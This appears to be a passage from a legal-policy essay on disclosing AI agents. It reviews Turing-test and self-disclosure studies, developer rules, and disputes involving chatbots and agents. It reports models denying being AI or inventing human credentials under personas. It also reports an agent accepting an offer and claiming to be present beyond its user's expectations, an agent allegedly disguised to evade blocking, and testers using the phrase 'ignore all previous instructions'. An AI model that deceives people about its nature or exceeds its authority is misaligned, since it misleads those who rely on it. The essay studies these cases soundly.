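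Eight people from one field are too few to establish how common this is, and the researchers relied on the students' own accounts of their habits. But the pattern is familiar. A tenant, for example, may have very little trust in what her landlord's AI agent tells her about her deposit and still act on it, because the landlord's office doesn't answer the phone. Telling her that it is an AI would lower her trust but wouldn't give her anyone better to ask.

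Raees and Papangelis (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a broader review of 22 experiments on decisions people made with the help of AI. They explain that the aim should be appropriate reliance, which means following the AI when it is right and ignoring it when it is wrong, and that measures of trust don't show whether people do this. Attempts to improve reliance, for instance by explaining the AI's reasoning, had mixed results: seven studies reported an improvement, five a deterioration and six no clear effect.

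A notice that makes everyone a little more suspicious could therefore have no effect on what people do, or could make them reject good and bad advice alike. In the loan experiment, customers trusted the bot less and also bought less, but they could hang up, while the tenant has no other source of help.

The distinction also affects what counts as evidence in a lawsuit, because inducement is about conduct. Even if a survey found that nine out of ten people distrust AI agents, a deployer could argue that most of them would have signed the same contract. A claimant who had told others that she trusted the agent would still have to show that she acted on its words. Records of what she did next, such as turning down another offer because the agent told her to, would help her more than her opinion of AI.

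## Whether people can tell, and whether models admit it when asked

If people could recognise an AI agent from the way it writes or speaks, they would seldom need to be told. Researchers test whether they can with versions of the Turing test, which the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. In the standard form, an interrogator exchanges text messages with a person and a machine at the same time and then decides which is the person.

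### Conversations in text

For *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) recruited 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds of up to five minutes, four as the interrogator and four as the person competing with the machine. The first results appeared in 2025.

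The researchers told every language model to convince the interrogator that it was human, and gave it background such as recent news. They also gave some models the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, they included ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. The table gives the percentage of games in which the interrogator picked the machine as the human. Guessing would produce 50%.

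| Machine | Students | Prolific | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69 | 76 | 73 |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45 | 65 | 56 |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26 | 47 | 38 |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28 | 42 | 36 |
| ELIZA | 18 | 27 | 23 |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17 | 25 | 21 |

When GPT-4.5 was given a persona, interrogators picked it as the human more often than they picked the actual human. Without the persona, they usually chose correctly, and GPT-4.5 did not pass as human significantly more often than ELIZA.

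Interrogators often based their verdicts on style, such as a typing error, or on how smoothly the conversation went. They seldom mentioned knowledge or reasoning. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen explained that the models won by making mistakes as a human would. A deployer who has Sam make typing errors is therefore using one of the cues people rely on most.

People still could not reliably tell the AI from a human when they had more time. Jones and Bergen repeated the test with 205 people and 15-minute games, in which the median conversation had 22 messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5, which also passed with a suitable prompt.

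In the five-minute games, neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots consistently affected accuracy. The most accurate interrogators typed nonsense or sent commands such as "ignore all previous instructions", though they may simply have been more skilful players. People are unlikely to try either tactic in an ordinary transaction, such as selling a car to a polite buyer.

### Other settings and voices

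The seller has a harder task than an interrogator, because she has no human beside Sam for comparison and nobody has warned her that one of her buyers may be a machine. *Who are you?* describes a game in which players also had no comparison but knew they might be talking to a bot. More than 1.5 million players had two-minute chats with a single partner, either a person or a bot with a persona, and they recognised the bots only 60 per cent of the time.

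Smaller tests in 2026 had similar results. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a language model passed a test in Finnish completed by 36 people. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), 17 people and 19 models judged one another in group discussions, and participants sometimes mistook models for humans. Both samples are too small to give a reliable error rate, but the Finnish result is a reason to doubt that speaking a less common language protects people from mistaking a model for a human.

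People are better at recognising machines in spoken conversation. *Human or Machine?* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,968 judgments of dialogues involving nine systems that listen and reply in speech, and none of the systems passed. Judges correctly classified 84 per cent of the dialogues between a human and a machine, but they also suspected a machine in about 30 per cent of the dialogues between two humans. AI models tested as judges did much worse than people. One, Baichuan-Audio, recognised a machine only 15 per cent of the time, so a phone app that screens calls for AI could not yet replace a disclosure notice.

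People may no longer be able to tell much from the voice alone. *RealityTest* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026), a study by the UK's AI Security Institute, cites an experiment in which listeners identified AI-generated speech correctly only 60 per cent of the time. The systems in the Turing test probably failed because of how they conversed as well as how they sounded, and developers are working on both.

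### What a reasonable person would notice

Several disclosure laws depend on whether a reasonable person may be, or is likely to be, misled. Maine's "may mislead" standard is easy to meet. If four in ten players who know that a bot might be present still mistake one for a person, an unlabelled bot may well mislead a consumer who hasn't been warned.

The phrase "likely to be misled" in California's AB 1609 is more demanding. If "likely" means more than half the time, a 40 per cent error rate falls short, while the 73 per cent for GPT-4.5 with its persona is enough. The same model could therefore require a notice under one set of instructions and not under another. This emphasizes the deployer's choices, which seems right. It also gives a regulator written evidence to examine, because the deployer has to write the persona down. An instruction to use slang and make small mistakes would be good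 evidence of an intent to pass as human, which must be shown under California's 2018 law and is otherwise hard to prove.

Turing tests can't settle such a case alone, because participants are trying to spot the AI, and the results don't show what people assume when they aren't looking for one. But the results do counter a deployer's claim that the seller was careless not to notice, and they make it hard for the provider of a fluent chatbot to argue that its nature is "obvious" under the EU's AI Act.

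Many people are unsure whether they are dealing with a human or an AI, rather than deceived about it. *RealityTest* surveyed 503 people, representative of the UK population, about specific situations in which they had felt this uncertainty. Of these, 62.6 per cent had felt it, and customer service accounted for 90 per cent of the situations they described. The question was about doubt, so the answers don't show how many people want a notice that they are dealing with an AI.

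A customer who is unsure whether she is dealing with a person or an AI has not formed a false belief, which weakens any claim that the company misled her. She also can't easily settle the question by herself, and wrong guesses can harm honest people. *Who are you?* mentions an earlier Turing test in which interrogators judged real people to be human only 66 per cent of the time. A private buyer who types his own messages may miss out on a car because the seller takes him for a bot.

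### What developers tell their models to do

Someone unsure whether they are talking to an AI can ask, and the answer depends partly on how the developer trained the model. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published long documents on how their models should behave. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) mostly describes considerations for the company's model, Claude, to weigh, but it also lists some things Claude should never do.

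*Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the rule that Claude must "never deny being an AI to a user who sincerely wants to know", even while playing an AI persona with another name. Claude must also never deceive "the human" into thinking they are talking with a person. The ban on deception is broader than the ban on denial, since it would cover Sam's lunch break in version two. It might even cover silence, if the dealership had set Sam up so that sellers would take it for a person.

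The ban on denial protects "a user", which may mean only the man who sent the assistant and not the seller. South Korea's disclosure law has the same problem. The ban on deception avoids it by referring to "the human", which can naturally include the seller.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. The Spec's chain of command puts OpenAI's own rules first, then the instructions of the developer who builds a product on the model, and then the user's. Developers and users can override most of the guidelines, within the limits of OpenAI's top-level rules.

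Under such a system, a rule's rank matters as much as its wording. If admitting to being an AI were only a default, the dealership could switch it off with one line in Sam's instructions. The seller would be protected only if OpenAI made it a rule that nobody else can change. The Spec also says models should help users make their own best decisions. A scripted denial of being an AI would work against that aim, but a general aim gives a model less direction than a flat ban on denial.

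### When a question is sincere

Anthropic bars its models from denying that they are AI only when someone asks sincerely, which leaves room for fiction. A question is sincere if the person asking wants to know what she is talking to. Suppose a user is writing a detective story with an AI and has a suspect ask the detective, "Are you even human?" She already knows the answer and wants the story to continue. But if she stops and writes, "Wait, is there a person typing this?", she is asking sincerely, and the model should drop the character.

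It matters who set up the fiction. The detective writer agreed to it, while the car seller has never heard of any role-play. The dealership may tell Sam to "stay in character", but that can't make her question part of the fiction. A model given only the dealership's instructions and her question should therefore assume that she is asking sincerely.

Companion chatbots produce harder cases. A lonely user who has spoken to the same character every night for a year may ask, "Are you real?" The question could be part of the romance, or she could be confused. *RealityTest* notes that users may become less aware of what they are talking to. A model in doubt should treat the question as sincere, because leaving her deceived about something important is worse than spoiling one evening's conversation.

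*Disclosure By Design* proposes that a system answer truthfully whenever someone directly asks whether it is human or AI, so the model doesn't have to judge whether the question is sincere. Questions about a role would not require disclosure. An AI could answer yes to "Are you a maths tutor?" because software can perform that role. This rule is easier to test than one based on sincerity, but it would interrupt some stories.

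However, the distinction between identity and role doesn't clearly cover Anna, the AI tutor with an invented biography. A parent who asks, "Are you an experienced teacher?" may think she is asking about a person. If Anna says yes and describes ten years in a classroom, the parent gets a false answer to the question she meant to ask, even though she never used the word "human" or "AI".

### Personas with a human past

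Diep (2025) tested almost exactly this situation in *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, which first appeared as *Self-Transparency Failures in Expert-Persona LLMs*. Diep told 16 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, to be a neurosurgeon, a financial adviser, a classical musician or a small business owner. The neurosurgeon's instructions mentioned 25 years of experience. For comparison, the models also answered with no instructions and as an ordinary AI assistant.

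Diep then asked four questions about the model's expertise, beginning with how it had acquired its knowledge. None asked whether it was an AI. Each of the 16 models went through 50 conversations in each of the six conditions, which gave 19,200 answers. Another AI model marked whether each answer acknowledged, directly or indirectly, that it came from an AI.

Without a professional persona, the models did so in more than 99 per cent of answers. With one, the average fell to 36 per cent:

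- 60 per cent as a financial adviser
- 34 per cent as a small-business owner
- 27 per cent as a classical musician
- 24 per cent as a neurosurgeon

The neurosurgeon persona's disclosure rate on the first question was under 4 per cent. In one conversation the model claimed to have completed medical school and a six-year residency and to have performed thousands of operations. A patient who relied on these false qualifications would have a far stronger case than the car seller has in version one.

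Larger models were not reliably more open about being AI. Average disclosure rates ranged from 3 to 74 per cent across the 16 models, and the number of parameters, a rough measure of a model's size, explained very little of the difference.

Diep also tried adding a sentence to the neurosurgeon's instructions. "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" raised the disclosure rate from 23 to 67 per cent, while "Always prioritize honesty" raised it only to 26. Telling the model that it was "roleplaying as" a neurosurgeon lowered the rate to 12 per cent, perhaps because the models then treated the questions as part of the roleplay. The instruction to answer honestly about its nature raised the rate by more than ten percentage points in twelve models but lowered it by eight in one.

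The experiment is better evidence of whether models volunteer that they are AI than of whether they admit it, since nobody asked them directly. Diep also used only one wording for each persona, and the neurosurgeon's was more boastful than the financial adviser's, so profession may not explain the gap between them. Still, a deployer who gives an agent a human career should expect it to invent the details, and can easily add a sentence telling it not to.

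### Direct questions

Two studies from the AI Security Institute tested how models respond when asked directly whether they are AI. *Disclosure By Design* put 20 versions of the question to each of six text models under 35 sets of instructions, ten times each. *RealityTest* used questions that people wrote or spoke in five languages, and tested 17 text models and 6 speech models in roles such as a bank's customer-service agent.

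Most models usually admit that they are AI when they aren't pressured to do otherwise. The table gives the percentage of direct questions that drew a clear admission under different instructions. The *RealityTest* figures come from the three most open text models and the three most open speech models.

| Instructions | *Disclosure By Design*, text models | *RealityTest*, most open models |
|---|---|---|
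| No role | Almost 100 for most models | 75 to 91 |
| A role or persona | Under 50 for most models | 52 to 78 |
| An order not to say it is an AI | Under 1.5 | 3 to 27 |

The role alone caused much of the drop in honesty, even though the instructions in the second row didn't mention hiding the AI. A company that calls its agent Jane and describes her personality may make the agent less honest without meaning to. Like the private man in version three, it could then owe its customers an explanation for a denial that nobody told the agent to make.

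Models also differed widely. In the role-based test in *RealityTest*, Claude Haiku 4.5 admitted being an AI in response to 92 per cent of direct questions, Claude Opus 4.6 to 66 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4 to 52 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 did so 86 per cent of the time and its older GPT-4o 13 per cent, so a developer can evidently improve this behaviour a lot. Google's models were among the least likely to admit it. These figures describe models available in spring 2026, and later ones may do better.

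Among the text models, the wording of the question explained more of the variation in answers (26 per cent) than the choice of model did (18 per cent). Even Haiku 4.5 admitted being an AI less than half the time for some phrasings of the question. Models also admitted it less often in scenarios involving deception, such as financial scams.

In the first study, GPT-4o admitted to being an AI more often in voice than in text, but in the second, all four models tested both ways admitted it slightly less often in speech. The second study used recordings of real people asking, which is closer to a phone call, but its spoken questions differed from its written ones.

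Claude Opus 4.6 shows the clearest apparent conflict with a developer's own rules. With no role, it admitted being an AI close to 90 per cent of the time. When it was told "Never say you are AI", the rate fell below 5 per cent. This does not necessarily break Anthropic's ban on denial, because the study counted evasive answers as failures along with outright claims to be human. A reply such as "Let's get back to your account" would have failed the test without denying anything. The low rate shows that a deployer can stop Opus 4.6 from telling someone who asks that it is an AI, but not how often it lied.

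*Disclosure By Design* argues that building honesty into the model has an advantage over on-screen labels, because a dishonest deployer can remove a label. Its results undermine this argument for current models, since a one-sentence instruction removes the honesty too. When the researchers added an instruction to always disclose when asked, models that were also told to hide that they were AI still admitted it less than 25 per cent of the time. The researchers suggest stronger measures, such as training models to resist instructions to hide that they are AI, or adding a filter that detects the question and supplies a truthful answer.

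Because the deployer's instructions matter so much, a model's good score doesn't guarantee that products built with it will behave as well. Sam and an honest booking assistant could run on the same model. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents products, covering 30 widely used agents in areas that include safety and how they interact with the wider online world. An authority enforcing a disclosure duty would also have to examine each agent as the deployer runs it.

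### People who don't ask

Disclosure on request also fails if people don't ask, or if what they say doesn't count as asking. *RealityTest* asked 784 people in 49 countries, after they read or heard the end of an ambiguous conversation, what they would say next to find out whether they were dealing with a human or an AI. In one conversation, "Charlie" from a children's charity answers every hesitation instantly and requests details for a monthly donation.

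| Response | Share (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Raised directly whether it was human or AI | 31 |
| Asked about personal life, feelings or credentials | 18 |
| Asked it to do something, such as join a video call | 11 |
| Tried a trick that exposes AI | 3 |
| Didn't test it explicitly | 37 |

Some people in the last row had misunderstood the task, but others kept talking, checked whether the charity was genuine or ended the conversation. The first row is also broad, because it includes remarks such as "Definitely a bot" and requests to speak to a real person. These might not trigger Utah's duty to disclose, which requires a clear and unambiguous question.

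People had reasons to avoid asking whether they were talking to a machine. They were less direct in dating conversations, probably because the question would insult a real match. The car seller has a milder version of the same problem, since a real buyer may not like hearing that he sounds like a machine. Interrogators asked directly in only 19 per cent of Jones and Bergen's games, even though the goal was to identify the human. They had less reason to ask because they could expect the machine to lie.

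As a rough estimate, if 31 per cent of suspicious people ask directly and the agent admits being an AI in 66 per cent of those cases, as Opus 4.6 did in a role, about 20 per cent of suspicious people learn the truth this way (0.31 × 0.66). The figure is about 29 per cent with the most open model, and under 2 per cent with an agent that is told to hide that it is an AI and admits it 5 per cent of the time. Some people would also learn the truth by asking indirectly or asking twice. But the estimate is based on people whom the researchers had told to be suspicious, and the seller in version one isn't suspicious.

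*Disclosure By Design* accepts that its rule cannot directly help people who never think to ask, such as parents who hear a cloned voice pleading for ransom and believe it is their child. It suggests that public campaigns could teach people to ask, but that would help only if the answers were reliable. A seller who asks an AI and is told "I'm human" is worse off than one who stays unsure, because she stops looking for other signs. An honest deployer can avoid this problem with an upfront notice, because ordinary software can add it to every first message without relying on the model.

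## Disputes over undisclosed agents already in use

Some deployers have left out an upfront notice, though it is easy to add, and people who dealt with their agents have complained to reporters, a tribunal and a courthouse. Unlike the car seller, none of the complainants in the best-known disputes asked to cancel a deal because an AI had handled the other side.

### Early complaints

The first big public argument came in May 2018, when Google played recordings of its telephone assistant, Duplex, booking a haircut and calling a restaurant. Duplex said "um" and "mm-hmm", and the employees who answered apparently took it for a person. Critics called this deceptive, and within days Google promised that Duplex would identify itself.

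Some landlords gave their software human names. The New York Times' *When Your Building Super Is an A.I. Bot* (2024) described an apartment complex in Dallas where a bot called Matt texted tenants about repairs and another called Lisa answered questions from prospective tenants. EliseAI, a New York company that makes such bots, serves the owners of about 2.5 million American apartments, according to Futurism. Its chief executive, Minna Song, said people come to leasing offices and ask for Elise by name.

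Slashdot's *AI Now Helps Manage 16% of America's Apartments* quotes a renter who had the same experience in California. The renter arrived for a tour and asked for "Grace P", the leasing agent who had sent the emails. The woman at the front desk said Grace was an AI assistant. The discovery was harmless because the renter had not yet signed a lease.

Landlords also use bots to collect late rent. EliseAI's bot takes a friendlier or firmer tone depending on the tenant's payment history, according to CRE Daily's *Multifamily Using AI for Rent Collections as Delinquencies Rise*, and critics say that tenants may not realise it is a bot unless they ask. Eric Dunn, the litigation director of the National Housing Law Project, called the lack of upfront disclosure "unfair and deceptive". American consumer-protection statutes use the same words, but Dunn was giving an opinion that no reported judgment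 appears to have tested.

In 2024, *Wired* reporters tested a voice agent from Bland AI, a company that sells telephone agents to businesses. They told it to pose as a human caller from a skin clinic and ask an imaginary 14-year-old patient for photographs of her upper thigh, and it did both. In later tests it claimed to be human without being told to. No real patient was on the line, so nobody had a claim, but a clinic that bought the software could have been in the same position as the private man in version three, whose assistant lied without his knowledge.

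### Moffatt v Air Canada

The case usually cited on a business's responsibility for its chatbot is *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. Jake Moffatt needed to fly after his grandmother died. The chatbot on Air Canada's website told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the cheaper bereavement fare within 90 days. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow applications after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay him the difference.

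Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told Moffatt. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the submission "remarkable". It held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether the information came from an ordinary page or a chatbot. It also saw no reason why Moffatt should have checked one part of the site against another. It awarded him C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

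Many reports overstate the decision's scope. The tribunal does not bind other courts, even in British Columbia. It ordered damages for a careless false statement and did not hold that the chatbot had made a contract. Moffatt did not complain that anyone had hidden the chatbot from him. But the tribunal's reasoning defeats the argument that a business can disown a statement because software composed it, whether or not the business disclosed the chatbot.

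### BMW Toronto

In 2026, Zack Giacomelli asked BMW Toronto whether it would buy back the 2021 BMW X3 it had sold him, which needed a major repair. Jalopnik's *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It* recounts that he received a text from "Quinn from BMW Toronto". Quinn asked about the car and offered C$27,162.79, exactly what he still owed on it. Giacomelli thought he was texting an employee. According to Carscoops, Quinn never identified itself as AI.

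Texts that Giacomelli shared with the broadcaster CBC show Quinn describing the offer as "no money owing, and no cash back". According to The Autopian, a car website, Giacomelli then asked for C$28,000, and Quinn replied that this "sounds reasonable" and suggested he come in at 3:30 that day to lock in the deal. Moments later a sales consultant phoned to revoke the offer. He said that Quinn was a chatbot and had made a mistake, and that the dealership would pay about C$20,000.

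The consultant's explanation was that Quinn was a chatbot and that the offer was an error. The first point is no excuse, because Ontario's Electronic Commerce Act of 2000 expressly allows a contract to form between an individual and an electronic agent, meaning a program that responds without human review. The error is a better excuse, but the dealership would generally have had to show that Giacomelli knew or should have known of it. The offer was 36 per cent above the dealership's own figure, which is a lot for a car in need of major repairs. But a remark such as "no money owing, and no cash back" makes the figure look deliberate, as if the dealership had decided to clear his loan and keep a customer.

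It is less certain that a contract bound the dealership. Miami Herald's *BMW Dealer Pays Up After AI Chatbot Makes Costly X3 Offer* says Giacomelli accepted the first offer. Edelstein (2026), in *BMW Dealer Forced to Pay $5,000 Extra for Used X3*, says he made a counteroffer, which fits the texts better. In common-law countries, a counteroffer normally ends the offer it answers. The only possible contract would then have been for C$28,000, and only if "sounds reasonable" and an appointment amounted to acceptance. A lawyer CBC consulted thought it reasonable to believe there was an agreement.

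The dispute ended without a court ruling. The dealership reinstated the offer of C$27,162.79 after CBC contacted it, and Giacomelli accepted at once. The sales manager, Scott Shadbolt, said a human employee's miscommunication had led the chatbot to treat the loan balance as the buyback price. The Miami Herald reports that the dealership will use only human employees for such transactions.

Giacomelli told CBC that he felt embarrassed and angry "that I've been negotiating with this bot". He still wanted the money, and argued that a company that replaces its employees with AI should honour what the AI says. People can resent the concealment of an AI and still want the deal it offered, so their anger is weak evidence that they would have refused the deal had they known.

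### A rent extension in North Carolina

Laura Mack, a tenant at Colony Townhome Apartments in Raleigh, had fallen $3,934.17 behind on rent. On 8 November 2026 she received an email asking when she would like to pay. She chose the end of the month, and the reply read, "Paying on November 30, the last day of the month, works." According to Bored Panda's *Woman Gets Evicted Despite Having Written Confirmation Of Rent Extension* (2026), she took this to mean she had until then to pay or find somewhere else to live.

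*Landlord's AI Makes Rent Deal With Woman, Actual Landlord Breaks Deal* (Landymore, 2026) describes emails to a tenant that looked as though a person in the leasing office had written them. They expressed sympathy about a hole in her bathroom ceiling and ended "Best regards, Colony Townhome Apartments". The complex had told residents in December 2025 that an AI agent called Olivia could handle questions about rent and maintenance. Olivia's messages were supposed to carry an AI label, but these had none.

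Sarnowski (2026) reports in *Was a Raleigh tenant evicted because an AI assistant approved her late* that an eviction notice followed on 16 November and that Mack had to leave on the 19th. Mack says that when she confronted the leasing office, an employee told her that Olivia had granted the extension by mistake. She went to the Wake County courthouse on the day of the eviction. DRMahfouz (2026) reports in a newsletter post, *Woman Evicted After Landlord’s AI Assistant Allegedly Said She Could Delay $3,934*, that this did not stop the eviction and that the landlord had not publicly confirmed the employee's explanation.

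The landlord's spokesman, Alfred Leach, said in its defence on 24 November that Mack already knew of the eviction and that "a payment arrangement would not change the court-ordered lockout" (Miraflor, 2026, *How did a North Carolina tenant get evicted because of AI?*). On this account, she would have lost her home even if a human had written the emails. The dates make part of this plausible. North Carolina gives tenants ten days to appeal an eviction judgment before a landlord can obtain an order to remove them, so the court had probably ruled before the first email arrived.

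But the defence is incomplete, because a landlord that wins an eviction order does not normally have to use it. The landlord could have waited until 30 November, as the email suggested it would. It is less clear whether it had to, because a promise to accept money late is often not a binding contract, since the debtor gives nothing in return for the extra time. Mack would do better to argue that the landlord gave up its right to evict her before the 30th and that she relied on this. She would then have to show what she would otherwise have done, such as borrowing the money or moving her belongings in time.

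The missing label could help her with that argument. The landlord could say that she should have checked with a person before relying on an unusual concession if the email had identified Olivia as an AI. It can hardly say that when the email appeared to come from the office itself.

*Woman Evicted Due To Rent Agreement Made By AI Chatbot* (Hill, 2026) reported on 2 December that Mack was still fighting the eviction. No court appears to have ruled on whether the emails bound the landlord.

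The tenant wants the landlord to keep its word. "If you told me till the 30th, I'll get out by the 30th," she said. Jim Burgin, a state senator whose bill to require AI disclosure has repeatedly stalled, said that "notification is one thing, and I think liability is another." He was right to separate them, because labeling the emails as AI-written would not have given her eleven more days in her home.

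### A keyboard on Facebook Marketplace

A real case now resembles the example of the private buyer in the car sale, whose assistant writes things he knows nothing about. Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, let Muse, Meta's personal AI agent, manage his Facebook Marketplace listings for a day in autumn 2026. According to Chatbots Behaving Badly, a website about AI failures, a buyer named Usman offered C$10 for a used keyboard that Robb had listed at C$15.

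Muse accepted the offer and sent Usman the address of Robb's building. Usman arrived at about 9:15 p.m. with his wife and daughter and sent a photograph of the door. At 9:27, Robb's account replied, "Yep, I'm here!" Robb was out and had never heard of Usman. Nobody came down, and the family left at 9:38. Robb received a bad rating, and his account later sent Usman an apology and an offer to try another day.

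Robb had given Muse more freedom than he realised. He had typed in his address as the pickup location and chosen "Allow Always" when Muse asked permission to run the listing. He thought this let Muse answer messages, but expected it to consult him before accepting an offer. He had also told it to keep conversations "short, casual, and human".

Robb would probably have failed if he had tried to get out of the sale by saying he never approved the price. Usman saw an acceptance from Robb's account, and Robb had chosen a setting that let software reply for him. Usman could in theory have insisted on receiving the keyboard, but C$10 is too little to justify a lawsuit.

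"Yep, I'm here!" resembles the lunch break in version two but did more damage, because Usman acted on it and kept his family waiting. A notice that Robb's AI assistant was answering would have given Usman a reason to ask whether Robb himself had confirmed the meeting. Giacomelli and Mack would have had the same reason to check. In all three cases, people would have known from a notice which statements they needed to confirm, and Robb might have kept his good rating.

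### Identifying an agent to a website

Meta runs both Muse and Marketplace, so it could know that software was answering from Robb's account, but Usman could not. A platform operator can therefore know an agent is involved when the person on the other side does not. A lawsuit about identifying agents to platforms offers little guidance on identifying them to the people they deal with.

The best-known lawsuit over an undisclosed agent is *Amazon v Perplexity*. Perplexity makes Comet, a browser with an AI agent that can log in to a customer's Amazon account and shop for them. Amazon sued in November 2025, alleging that Perplexity disguised Comet as an ordinary Chrome browser so that Amazon could not recognise and block it. Perplexity replied that its users had authorised the agent to act for them. In March 2026 a federal judge in California granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary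 order that applies until trial. An appeals court then put the order on hold while Perplexity appealed.

Amazon relies on laws against unauthorised access to computers and wants control over which software enters customers' accounts. It does not allege that Comet tricked an employee into believing they were chatting with a shopper. If Amazon wins, Comet may have to identify itself in the technical data that a browser sends to a site. A person selling a keyboard would never see that data, so the ruling could still leave Muse free to write as Robb.

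### Who tried to withdraw

In the Toronto and Raleigh cases, the deployer refused to honor what the agent had offered, and Air Canada did much the same when it disowned its chatbot's advice. Giacomelli wanted his C$27,162.79 and Mack wanted her extra days, so rescission would have helped neither of them. Giacomelli's case is the clearer example because the dealership gave the chatbot's involvement as a reason for withdrawing. Mack's landlord officially relied on the court order, and the claim that an employee blamed Olivia comes only from Mack.

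Giacomelli's dispute with the dealership bears on any proposal to penalise concealment by undoing contracts. If a hidden AI made the contract voidable, Giacomelli could have declined to cancel, and the rule would not have affected him. If it made the contract void, the dealership could have argued that it owed him nothing because it had failed to identify Quinn as an AI, and a rule meant to punish deployers would have rewarded one.

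Disclosure could also help a deployer avoid being bound by its agent's offers. A dealership might add to every message, "I'm an AI assistant, and my offers are not final until a manager confirms them." The notice is honest and useful, and a customer who read it could hardly complain if the manager said no. But it leaves the customer with less than Giacomelli got. People who deal with agents may therefore need a rule that binds deployers to what their agents agree to as much as they need a notice.

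Three or four cases are too few to show how often deployers, rather than the people they misled, try to withdraw. If a chatbot offers a customer C$7,000 too much, a dispute follows quickly, because the business notices its loss and the customer has texts to show a reporter. But there may be no dispute when a chatbot persuades a customer to accept C$7,000 too little, since the business is content and the customer may never learn that the offer was low or that software made it. The published cases therefore probably overrepresent people who want enforcement relative to those who would want to cancel.

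The number of articles is also misleading, because most accounts of the BMW dispute repeat CBC's reporting and most accounts of Mack's eviction repeat that of WRAL, a local broadcaster. Ten articles may come from one set of interviews. Publicity changed the result in Toronto, where the dealership restored its offer only after CBC called. A customer without a journalist's help might have had to accept C$20,000 or sue.

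### No contract cancelled for concealment alone

No published decision appears to have cancelled a contract solely because one party hid its use of AI. The nearest examples also involve other wrongs. In 2014, the dating company JDI Dating agreed to pay $616,165 to settle charges by the US Federal Trade Commission. The Commission alleged that the company had sent new users computer-generated messages from fake profiles to get them to buy memberships, which they needed to reply. Users got money back through the settlement, so no court had to rule on their contracts. The deception also went beyond hiding automation, since users were paying to meet people who did not exist.

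The absence of a decision is weak evidence that a court would refuse to cancel a contract. Many of the sums are too small to justify a lawsuit, and businesses can settle the embarrassing cases, as BMW Toronto did. A lawyer whose client has a stronger complaint, such as a false statement about the price or the product, will put that first, and the judge may never reach the question of whether a human or an AI was typing. A seller in version three would be best placed to raise it if she could prove that she would have refused had she known she was dealing with an AI, but none of these disputes involves such a seller. Giacomelli, Mack and Usman all had reason to believe that they were dealing with a human, and none is reported to have asked.
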